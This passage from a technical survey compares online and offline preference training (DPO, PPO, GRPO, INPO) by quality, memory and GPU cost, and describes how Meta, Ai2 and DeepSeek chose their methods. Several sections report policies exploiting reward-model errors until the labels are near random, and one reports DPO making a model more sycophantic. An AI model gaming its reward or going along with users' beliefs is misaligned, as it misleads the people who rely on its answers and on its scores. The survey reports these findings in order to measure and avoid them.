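Online training may do better because it covers more of the possible responses, which matters in the theory of DPO. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline, so that it saw the same responses and labels in a different order. The new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on data from Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. Slight shuffling did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online DPO.

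The usefulness of a preference pair therefore depends partly on when it was sampled. If the policy would write each response in a pair only once in a million attempts, learning to prefer one of them has almost no direct effect on what users see. A fresh pair contains responses that the policy currently writes, so learning from it is more likely to change the policy's usual output.

Better responses in the fixed dataset did not solve the problem. The team built pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A developer who can run only offline DPO may therefore do better with pairs from their own model than with pairs entirely from a much stronger one.

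The online policies ranked the original pairs no better than chance, while the offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time. Being better at judging responses therefore does not explain why the online policies wrote better. The gap in writing quality also remained on most datasets when the team switched to a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

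### Choosing prompts and pairs

Online DPO generates responses during training, so the number sampled for each prompt affects how much compute it needs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of two responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The gap is 2.1 for four responses, 2.8 for eight and 3.5 for sixteen. Each doubling of the number of responses therefore widens the gap by less than the one before, and extreme scores are more often wrong, as they are in best-of-n.

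*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer more prompts. If every response takes the same compute, its error bound is lower when the budget goes to new prompts rather than extra responses to old ones. This reason is weaker for long prompts, because a model can process a prompt once and reuse that computation for several responses. DPO also needs at least two responses per prompt to form a pair.

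Some researchers instead generate many responses and train on the most informative pairs. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks pairs of personalised responses by

$$\sigma(-m)\,\Delta q,$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality and $m$ is an estimate of the policy's DPO margin. A pair with a quality difference of 3 that the policy already ranks correctly, with a margin of 2, scores 0.36. A pair with a difference of only 1 that the policy ranks wrongly, with a margin of −1, scores 0.73, so the method prefers it. The selection happens once, before DPO training begins.

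Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, studied which pairs to send to human labellers when labels cost more than generation. They proved that, with enough labelled pairs, DPO's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

and that no method can do better than a bound of the same form. Here $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, $C$ is a constant, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of $\Sigma_D$. The matrix $I$ measures how much each direction of change in the parameters affects the policy's output, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction.

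Suppose there are two parameters, the first matters four times as much as the second, and each pair gives information about only one of them. If the developer divides the labels equally, the trace is $4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10$. Giving two-thirds of the labels to the first parameter lowers the trace to its minimum of 9, so the developer can reach the same bound with 10% fewer labels. The savings are larger when the pairs differ more in how much information they give.

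Selecting half of the 160,800 pairs in the HH dialogue data by this criterion gave a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model higher win rates than taking an arbitrary half, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The selection happens before any labelling or DPO training, so it mainly reduces the number of labels needed.

Selecting pairs seems less useful during online DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen in two stages, first by the policy's uncertainty about the prompt and then by the gap between the responses' implicit rewards. The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters and covered helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. Selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The team suggests that the policy's own responses are already relevant enough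 for random choice to work well.

Selection did sometimes prevent failed runs. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness, randomly chosen pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points on average under two of the judges, while selected pairs left it almost unchanged. The runs with random pairs varied widely, however, and the benefit of selection was much smaller with the other models.

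Selecting pairs also can't recover the compute used to generate the discarded responses. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about reasoning models and contrasts selection with filtering prompts, which can avoid generation altogether. The same holds for open-ended text, so a developer with little compute should first remove unhelpful prompts.

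### Quality for a given sampling cost

Fresh sampling is also limited, because the policy can learn only from responses it writes. If the starting model produces an excellent story ending once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it among eight responses is less than 0.01%. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for deliberately seeking unusual responses.

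They compared three relatives of iterative DPO. XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages exploration. INPO trains the policy to win comparisons against its own recent versions. Their method, DENPO, also trains a second policy to find responses from which the first can still learn. All three started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, used 20,000 prompts per round and took their preference labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The scores below are averages of three runs, but the GPU-hours, on H100s, come from one:

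| Method | Responses sampled | GPU-hours | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | none | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| XPO, three rounds | 960,000 | 38 | 40.8 | 45.3 |
| INPO, three rounds | 480,000 | about 22 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| DENPO, two rounds | 320,000 | 31 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| DENPO, three rounds | 480,000 | 48 | 47.9 | 55.1 |

DENPO was the most efficient per response. After two rounds, it had better scores than INPO had after three, with a third fewer responses. But it needed about 45% more GPU time because each round trains two policies. INPO is therefore the better choice in this experiment for a developer with only about 22 GPU-hours.

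In the one run that Nan and colleagues continued for six rounds, more computation did not help INPO. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 37.8 and its Arena-Hard score to 33.8, below the starting model's. DENPO did better with the extra computation, but it beat INPO's best checkpoint in that run by only one point on AlpacaEval 2 and two on Arena-Hard.

### The reward model returns

Online DPO usually needs a reward model, so the policy can again learn to exploit the reward model's errors. When Singhal and colleagues trained against a fixed reward model, its accuracy on the policy's new responses generally fell, and at some points it was close to chance, so the policy was training on nearly random labels. They got better results by occasionally collecting true preference labels for current responses and using them to update the reward model. On the task with the hidden word list, 100 new labels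 used this way worked as well as 300 labels used only to train the policy.

A weak judge can also make a damaged model look successful. In some of Oh and colleagues' harmlessness runs with DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, the policy won more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa, but its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger reward models caused less damage.

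An ensemble could help here as it does in PPO. In the earlier worked example, one member badly overrated response B. The ensemble's mean would make B the chosen response, while its minimum or median would correctly choose A. A developer could also discard pairs on which the members disagree. A scoring error large enough to reverse the order of a pair teaches the policy the wrong preference, even though online DPO ignores the size of the error once it has picked the pair.

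The main comparisons of online and offline DPO used a single reward or preference model, so they don't show how much an ensemble would help. The extra computation an ensemble needs depends on how much of the total goes into scoring. Replacing one reward model with five of the same size raises the total by 40% if scoring takes 10% of it, and triples the total if scoring takes half.

That share varies widely. For *Back to Blackwell* (2026), researchers sampled eight responses per prompt and collected ten judgements for each scored item. One pass took about 32 GPU-hours for generation, 800 for scoring and 24 for training. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), which relies on agreement between several evaluators, reports 6.4 GPU-hours for generation, 6.8 for scoring and 0.6 for training. Its total of 13.8 GPU-hours is about seven times the 2.0 it reports for plain DPO, but the DPO figure excludes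 the compute used to produce its preference pairs. Developers can reuse the scored responses to train the same policy with other losses, which spreads the compute over several experiments, but fully online training needs new responses for every run.

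## Measured and calculated compute costs

PPO needs about twice as much GPU memory as DPO, and an ensemble of reward models adds only moderately to that. In the best-known comparison, PPO took 14 times as much GPU time, but most of the difference seems to come from slow text generation, which newer systems speed up. Published times for DPO also usually leave out the time spent producing the preference pairs.

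### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

With common settings, each parameter in training takes 16 bytes of memory. The weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient 2, a more precise copy of the weight 4, and the two running averages that the standard optimiser, Adam, keeps for it 8. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes of its weight. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen. The table gives the totals in GB when every model has 8 billion parameters:

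| Method | Policy | Value model | Reference model | Reward models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | 128 | none | none | none | 128 |
| DPO | 128 | none | 16 | none | 144 |
| GRPO, one reward model | 128 | none | 16 | 16 | 160 |
| GRPO, five reward models | 128 | none | 16 | 80 | 224 |
| PPO, one reward model | 128 | 128 | 16 | 16 | 288 |
| PPO, five reward models | 128 | 128 | 16 | 80 | 352 |

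PPO's value model takes as much memory as eight frozen reward models. GRPO has no value model, so it needs less memory with an ensemble of five reward models than PPO needs with one. Going from one reward model to five raises total memory by 22% for PPO and 40% for GRPO.

DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, store the probabilities, and then train without it. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this to train a 70-billion-parameter model. They also processed the chosen and rejected responses separately, which lowered peak memory further. PPO and GRPO can't compute these probabilities in advance because the policy writes the responses during training.

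Five reward models with 1 billion parameters each take 10 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for five with 8 billion. If the value model also has 1 billion parameters, it takes 16 GB instead of 128 GB, and PPO with five reward models needs 170 GB in total. Five scoring heads on one 8-billion-parameter transformer take little more memory than the 16 GB that a single reward model of that size needs.

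LoRA reduces the memory needed to train the policy, so reward models take up a larger share of the total. Suppose a developer freezes the policy's 8 billion weights and trains an adapter with 1% as many parameters. The weights take 16 GB and the adapter 1.3 GB. The reference model takes no extra memory because it is the same model with the adapter switched off. DPO then needs about 17 GB, and GRPO with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about 33 GB. GRPO needs about 97 GB with five separate reward models, but only 34 GB with five adapters on one reward transformer. Ensemble designs that use less memory therefore matter most to developers who already use LoRA for the policy.

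Training the reward models does not raise peak memory. Each needs 128 GB, but the developer can train them one at a time before training the policy.

These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that training has to keep) and the caches that speed up generation, both of which can be large. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model reached a peak memory use of 88.9 GiB on each of eight H200 GPUs. The policy's 112 GB would take up only 14 GB per GPU if the software divided it evenly. Smaller batches would lower the peak but usually make training slower.

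Zhang and colleagues did not have the hardware to run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models, even though the two extra models would have added only 28 GB, or 11% of the total by this method of counting.

### Where the time goes

The time in online training goes to generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy. If all the models are the same size, a count of arithmetic operations puts PPO on one response only about 25% above DPO on two responses of the same length. Running a model over a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes about six. For each token of a response, PPO needs about 20 operations per parameter: two for generation, two each for the reward, reference and value models, and 12 for updating the policy and the value model. DPO needs eight per token, or 16 for a pair of responses.

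Generation takes much longer than one would expect from this count, because a model writes one token at a time and the GPU must read all the weights from memory for each one. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading the 16 GB of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 milliseconds, and generating a 1,000-token response takes at least about 5 seconds. A reward model processes the same response in a single pass.

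Generating many responses at once lets them share each read of the model's weights, but the batch isn't finished until the longest response is. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined a million real conversations with language models. The median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. As the shorter responses finish, the GPUs have less and less to do.

Wang and colleagues found that generation took more than 68% of the time in RLHF with a policy, value model, reward model and reference model. The share depends heavily on response length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter model, generation took 37% of the time in a short first stage of reinforcement learning and 81% of a typical step in a longer second stage. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to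 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.

Most letters, summaries and chat replies are much shorter than that, so the figure from Wang and colleagues is probably the best guide for open-ended text. By that figure, scoring and updating take up to about 30% of the time. A novel chapter would be closer in length to the mathematics models' outputs.

### The marginal cost of an ensemble member

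Another reward model adds to the scoring stage and needs training of its own, but it does not change how long the policy takes to generate a response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives typical times for one PPO step with a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generating responses | 30–45 |
| Scoring with the reward model | 5–8 |
| Running the reference model | 4–6 |
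| Updating the models | 8–12 |
| Copying the new weights to the generating GPUs | 0–3 |

Four more reward models of the same size, running one after another, would add 20 to 32 seconds and make the step about 40% longer. If each has its own GPUs, they can all score at the same time and the step takes hardly any longer than before, though the total computation is the same as when they run one after another.

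Scoring can also overlap with generation, since the reward models can score finished responses while the policy is still generating others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured the benefit for a slower scoring method, not an ensemble. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the slower method lengthened each training step from 156 to 289 seconds when scoring waited for generation to finish, but only to 196 seconds when the two overlapped. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the step lengthened from 655 seconds to 874 without overlap and 766 with it.

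Replacing an ensemble of reward models with a single, more elaborate one may not save time. Some reward models write out a judgement instead of just producing a score, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) finds that they can be about five times slower than ordinary ones. At that speed, one of them would take about as long as an ensemble of five ordinary reward models.

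Training an ensemble's reward models can add more compute than running them. Suppose training one reward model takes 32 GPU-hours and training the policy takes 192, for a total of 224. Training four more reward models would add 128 GPU-hours. If scoring with one model took a tenth of the policy's training time, scoring with all five would add another 77. The total would be about 429 GPU-hours, nearly twice the original.

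Developers may not be able to save compute by training each ensemble member for less time. Ahmed and colleagues found that an ensemble of three separate models did not prevent overoptimisation unless each member trained for at least three passes through the preference data. Using published reward models avoids this training.

Training a reward-model ensemble can take longer than an entire DPO run. In *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024), training one reward model on the HH dialogue data took 2 hours 26 minutes, and DPO took 6 hours 56 minutes. At that rate, training five reward models one after another would take more than 12 hours.

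### The comparison in Tülu 3

While developing the Tülu 3 models, Lambert and colleagues timed PPO and DPO with the same prompts. They trained a reward model on the preference pairs they used for DPO, then ran PPO against it for 300,000 sampled responses. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers that typically hold eight GPUs each), and DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO therefore used about 56 node-hours, roughly 14 times as many as DPO.

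The two methods had similar average benchmark scores, with PPO slightly lower. PPO may have had more room to improve, because Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model once, without tuning it, and varied only PPO's KL penalty and learning-rate warm-up. They say that more tuning or computation could have raised PPO's score.

These scores also provide little evidence about the quality of open-ended text, so the comparison is better evidence about time. The Tülu 3 evaluation combines 12 scores, most of them for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and safety. Only one, AlpacaEval 2, measures the general quality of chat answers.

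If each node had eight H100s, PPO took 448 GPU-hours and DPO took 32. At $2 per H100-hour, the price *Olmo 3* (2025) uses for its cost estimate, that is about $900 for PPO and $64 for DPO. The 28 hours are for PPO itself, so training the reward model probably cost extra.

The 14-fold gap is much larger than the 25% difference in arithmetic. Most of the rest probably comes from slow generation, idle GPUs and software that used them inefficiently. All three can improve without changing the training method.

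### Faster online training

More recent runs needed much less GPU time per response. The GRPO run in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* would take an estimated 152 GPU-hours for about 460,000 responses. Nan and colleagues measured one round of INPO, a relative of iterative DPO, with 20,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt.

| Run | Responses | GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per response |
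|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in Tülu 3 | 300,000 | 448 (H100, assuming eight per node) | 5.4 |
| GRPO, 7 billion parameters | 460,800 | 152 (H200) | 1.2 |
| INPO, 8 billion parameters, one round | 160,000 | 7.2 (H100) | 0.16 |

The runs differ in hardware, response length and training per response, so the table does not isolate the effect of the method. For example, INPO's responses averaged only about 340 tokens. INPO also generates all the responses for a round in one large batch and trains on selected pairs instead of every response. Other online methods could share both advantages.

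Offline DPO on a model of the same size can take more GPU time than that round of INPO. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 4 hours 20 minutes on four A100s, or about 17 GPU-hours, for DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. An H100 is faster than an A100, and the datasets differ, so this does not mean that online training takes less computation in general. Still, a developer with enough compute for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model may also have enough for some online training.

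Asynchronous systems save time by generating the next batch of responses while the policy trains on the last one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this cuts the 70-billion-parameter PPO step from 50–75 seconds to 35–50, making training about 1.4 times as fast. The responses then come from a slightly older version of the policy, which probably does little harm, judging by Lanchantin and colleagues' results for semi-online DPO.

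Better scheduling also speeds up generation. At one moment in a test by Wang and colleagues, one group of GPUs was generating 24 responses while another was generating only one. Moving five responses to the second group raised their combined speed by 40%, from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens a second. Their system also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them in one pass. This makes generation faster without changing the probabilities of the responses.

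*Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) made DPO about 1.4 times as fast and reduced its peak memory use by randomly leaving out parts of the computation. Average accuracy fell slightly, and the effect on open-ended scores varied between benchmarks.

DPO on existing preference pairs took only slightly longer than supervised fine-tuning in *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025). One pass through the data with a 3-billion-parameter model on four A100s took 32 minutes for DPO and 28 minutes for supervised fine-tuning.

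### What the DPO figures leave out

The 4 hours for DPO do not include generating or labelling the preference pairs. The final set for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model had 271,409 pairs, and therefore more than 540,000 responses, compared with the 300,000 that the policy generated during the PPO run. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the pairs they generated themselves.

PPO needs preference pairs too, if the developer trains a reward model for it. The data then adds the same amount to both totals, so the difference stays the same but the ratio shrinks. If 250,000 pairs cost one cent each, or $2,500 in total, adding the training costs above gives about $2,560 for DPO and $3,400 for PPO. PPO then costs a third more than DPO, instead of 14 times as much. Human labellers would probably cost more than a cent per pair, which would bring the ratio closer to one.

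A developer who has a published reward model but no suitable preference pairs can start online training straight away. To use offline DPO, the developer would first have to generate responses and score them, the two stages DPO was supposed to avoid. DPO would still save some compute, because the developer can reuse the scored responses in later runs.

Some ways of making preference pairs waste computation. Lambert and colleagues expanded a dataset of 64,000 prompts from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing each prompt's responses in more ways. The larger set did no better on average, but adding new prompts helped. They also had five language models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a DPO model on each set of labels. The models' average scores were all between 56.6 and 57.3. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 21.4 with labels from GPT-4o Mini and 20.6 with labels from the larger GPT-4o, so a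 less expensive judge may be good enough.

DPO also needs tuning. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 15 runs on a dataset of about 259,000 preference pairs took 1,578 H100-hours, about 105 each. Evaluating the models from those runs, including intermediate versions, took another 500 hours. Nine runs on 60,000 shorter pairs took 169 hours, about 19 each.

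Skipping this work is risky. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst settings left the model worse than its supervised starting point. Settings also transferred badly between datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best of nine combinations on the larger dataset was the worst on the smaller one.

Short trial runs can reduce the compute needed. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the 8-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.76 with their final ranking. A developer could run all 15 combinations to that point and finish only the best three, which would take about 700 H100-hours instead of 1,578. Mahadik and colleagues warn that early results do not always identify the best final model.

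Reinforcement learning also needs tuning, and each trial usually takes longer. It has more ways to fail, too. The reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. Continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together took 327 GPU-hours.

At a larger scale, *Olmo 3* reports DPO runs on a 32-billion-parameter model at several learning rates, each taking about 18 hours on 64 GPUs. The team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Both projects trained models to reason at length, so these figures overstate the compute that reinforcement learning would need for ordinary chat or summaries.

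### Which budgets favour DPO

DPO's advantage is clearest for a developer with one small GPU and a suitable set of preference pairs. With LoRA, DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model leaves about 7 GB free on a 24 GB card. GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model does not fit on the card, and with a 1-billion-parameter reward model it leaves less than 5 GB for activations and generation caches.

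For full training on two 80 GB GPUs, DPO with stored reference probabilities leaves 32 GB for activations, while GRPO with one full-size reward model leaves none. On a node with eight such GPUs, even PPO with five full-size reward models uses 352 of the 640 GB. Memory is then less likely to determine the choice of method, and time matters more.

With about 50 H100-hours and an existing set of 60,000 preference pairs, a developer could run DPO two or three times at the rate Mahadik and colleagues measured. The same compute would be enough for about seven rounds of INPO if a good reward model is already available, but far too little for PPO as Lambert and colleagues ran it. At this scale, DPO uses much less compute than PPO, but not necessarily less than online training in general.

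About 450 H100-hours is enough for either one PPO run like the one in Tülu 3 or 14 DPO runs. The DPO runs are probably the better use of that compute, because good settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The best DPO settings had an 84.5% win rate against the worst, while Xu and colleagues found a 58% win rate for PPO over DPO, excluding ties.

Response length affects the choice of method at every budget. For replies of a few hundred tokens, online training can take only a few GPU-hours per round. For stories of several thousand tokens, generation takes much longer, and a reusable DPO dataset becomes more valuable. Extra reward models then add a smaller percentage to the compute for each online step, because generation accounts for more of the total.

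Training four extra reward models would take 128 GPU-hours, assuming 32 GPU-hours each as before. The same compute would be enough for several DPO runs on a dataset of 60,000 pairs, which is another reason to prefer lightweight heads on a published reward model when the budget is tight.

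## What model developers use and the reasons they give

Some developers use DPO first and then online reinforcement learning. Meta chose DPO over PPO in 2024, partly to save compute, while DeepSeek trained its 2026 models without DPO. None of the published methods discussed here trains a policy against an ensemble of reward models, though Meta used two related techniques.

### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

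According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's team tried PPO and other online algorithms for Llama 3, a family of open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They preferred DPO because it "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", most clearly on tests such as IFEval.

The first reason is easy to understand at that size. A value model as large as the biggest policy would take about 6.5 TB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, more than 80 GPUs with 80 GB each can hold. The second reason is less relevant to open-ended writing, because IFEval covers only checkable instructions. Ivison and colleagues also found no advantage for PPO on IFEval, although PPO did better on chat answers. Meta did not publish the scores from its comparison.

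Meta's version of DPO was also close to online training. In each of six rounds, annotators compared new responses from the latest models. The team ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, so the pairs resembled the policy's current outputs. It dropped pairs in which the annotators saw only a small difference.

Choosing DPO saved Meta the work of running PPO, but Meta still had to train a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It also had to generate 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt, and it used the reward model to pick the best one as an example for supervised fine-tuning.

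Meta also changed the DPO loss. DPO can make the chosen response less likely, so the team added a term that directly raises its probability. They also left formatting tokens out of the loss because including them could lead to repeated endings or answers that stopped abruptly. The team suspected that the loss was pushing these tokens' probabilities up and down at once, since the same tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected responses.

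### Online reinforcement learning after DPO

Later in 2024, Lambert and colleagues added a third training stage to their Tülu 3 models, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the policy receives a reward only when software confirms its answer is correct. The method suits mathematics problems and precise instructions. The developer doesn't need a trained reward model for them, and the policy has fewer scoring errors to exploit. A correct solution also receives the reward even if it looks nothing like the training examples.

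*Olmo 3*, from the same institute, uses the same order, with a version of GRPO as the last stage. The Olmo team tested whether DPO was worth keeping by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without it. The supervised model averaged 70.1 across ten benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. These figures come from single runs. Skipping DPO gave a higher final score on only two of the benchmarks, and by half a point at most.

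The two projects published scores after each stage, which show where the gains in chat quality came from. Each cell gives the score after supervised fine-tuning, then after DPO, then after reinforcement learning:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 405 billion | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 |
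| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32 billion | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |

DPO raised four models' scores on AlpacaEval 2 by between 7 and 28 points. Reinforcement learning then raised two of the models' scores by less than 2 points and lowered the other two by 2 and 10 points, but it improved all four models' performance in mathematics.

This doesn't mean that DPO is better for open-ended text, because reinforcement learning came after DPO had already produced the easier gains, and it trained mostly on other tasks. Tülu 3's final stage used only checkable tasks, and general chat made up 20% to 29% of the prompts in Olmo 3's final stage. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained models online on chat prompts alone, the models' AlpacaEval 2 scores rose a great deal.

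High AlpacaEval scores can also be misleading. The PPO models that Nathan Lambert trained with Ivison and others did well on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, but in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* (2024) Lambert called them "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

The Olmo team relied partly on their own reading of the model's responses when they decided to remove chat preference pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Removing these pairs lowered some benchmark scores, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the shorter, more direct answers that resulted. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way also did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because it made better use of the limited response length.

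### Preference pairs without a judge

Olmo 3's team built many of its preference pairs with a method called delta learning. They generated the chosen response with Qwen3 32B and the rejected one with the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. They used no annotator, judge or reward model for these pairs.

The contrast between the two responses mattered more than the quality of the better one. When the team fine-tuned a reasoning model on the chosen responses alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO on the pairs raised the score to 72.9.

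The team saw something similar with pairs labelled by a GPT model. Using stronger models to write the responses brought no overall improvement on an older dataset, because both responses in a pair were often good. The pairs became more useful when the team added responses from weak models and always used the worst response as the rejected one. Tang and colleagues had also found that offline training gained little from pairs written entirely by a strong policy.

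Delta learning raised a 7-billion-parameter chat model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.8 to 46.1. GPT-labelled pairs raised it to 47.0, and combining the two raised it to 49.8. A developer who can't afford a judge can therefore still get most of this improvement, but needs compute to run a 32-billion-parameter model that writes the chosen responses.

Training on unjudged pairs can also make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models go along with what a user believes. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. DPO on delta-learning pairs alone led to more sycophancy than DPO on GPT-labelled pairs alone, although AlpacaEval 2 had shown almost no difference between the two kinds of data.

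### Judges and written criteria for open-ended tasks

A developer who has built a system for online training on mathematics can also use it for open-ended prompts if there is a way to score the answers. The Olmo team used Qwen3 32B as a judge to score each chat response from 0 to 1, comparing it with a reference answer if the dataset had one. The team included chat prompts in the same reinforcement learning run as mathematics, code and instruction following.

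Including chat tasks in training helped prevent overoptimisation. When the team trained only on checkable instructions, IFEval scores rose while AlpacaEval scores fell. With the full mixture of tasks, IFEval improved about as much and AlpacaEval stayed high. The team credits the judge's reward with keeping the chat responses well formed. They also left out the KL penalty and saw no overoptimisation or instability as a result.

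DeepSeek went further in replacing the traditional reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each domain, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. A single final model then learns from more than ten of these specialists. It generates its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. The pipeline has no DPO stage.

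For tasks that software can't check, DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output only a number, because they need extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy judges responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this works better and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but its description of the method includes no measurements to support either claim.

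Using the policy as the judge saves the memory that a separate reward model would need. But it may be risky, because the model may overlook the same flaws when judging as it did when writing. Judging also takes longer than scoring with a reward model, since the model has to write out its reasoning. In 2024, Interconnects favoured ordinary reward models because they were faster and, at the time, better at ranking responses than general language models asked to judge them.

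*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a research project on agents that write long reports, calculates a reward from a rubric. A language model scores the report on each criterion from 0 to 4, and the software rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The rubric reward is then $(3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67$. The rubric reward makes up half of the total reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool.

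A rubric can also combine criteria that software can check, such as a word limit, with criteria that need a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses such rubrics to train on fully and partly checkable tasks together in a single GRPO run.

### Ensembles and separate reward models

Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, but these were not an ensemble because they measured different things. If a user asks how to make a poison, a detailed answer might score 3 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, and both scores could be right. If two members of a helpfulness ensemble gave those scores, at least one would be badly wrong. A penalty for disagreement therefore makes sense for the ensemble, but for Llama 2's two models it would treat a real conflict between aims as uncertainty.

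The same is true of a rubric's criteria and of DeepSeek's specialists, which serve different purposes. Tülu 3 did not use an ensemble either. Lambert and colleagues released one 8-billion-parameter reward model for all three policy sizes.

The Llama 3 team averaged the weights of reward models, and also of policies, from runs with different data or settings. This resembles *WARM* and shares its drawback of hiding any disagreement between the original models. Meta did not report how much the averaging improved the reward model.

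Meta also combined two estimates of quality when choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning: the reward model's score and a rating from Llama 3 itself. The two often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if either was high. This rule finds more of the good examples, but it also lets in bad ones that only one of the estimates overrates. It would be a poor rule for scoring a policy during reinforcement learning, because the policy could get a high score by exploiting errors in either estimate.

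### What developers' choices leave unexplained

Developers also choose methods for practical reasons that have little to do with text quality. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter web research agent with supervised fine-tuning and DPO because online training was expensive. In their trial, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They list the search cost of their own training as zero, but this can't include making the training data, which came from an agent searching the live web.

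The results don't show which method is better, even for research agents. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, OffSeeker scored 51.5 and a model of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning scored 47.6. On a test of web browsing in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6 and the other model scored 31.8. Neither test measures open-ended writing.

Zhou and colleagues also list Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as trained with both offline and online methods. Their offline category includes supervised fine-tuning, so the listing does not show whether Moonshot used DPO.

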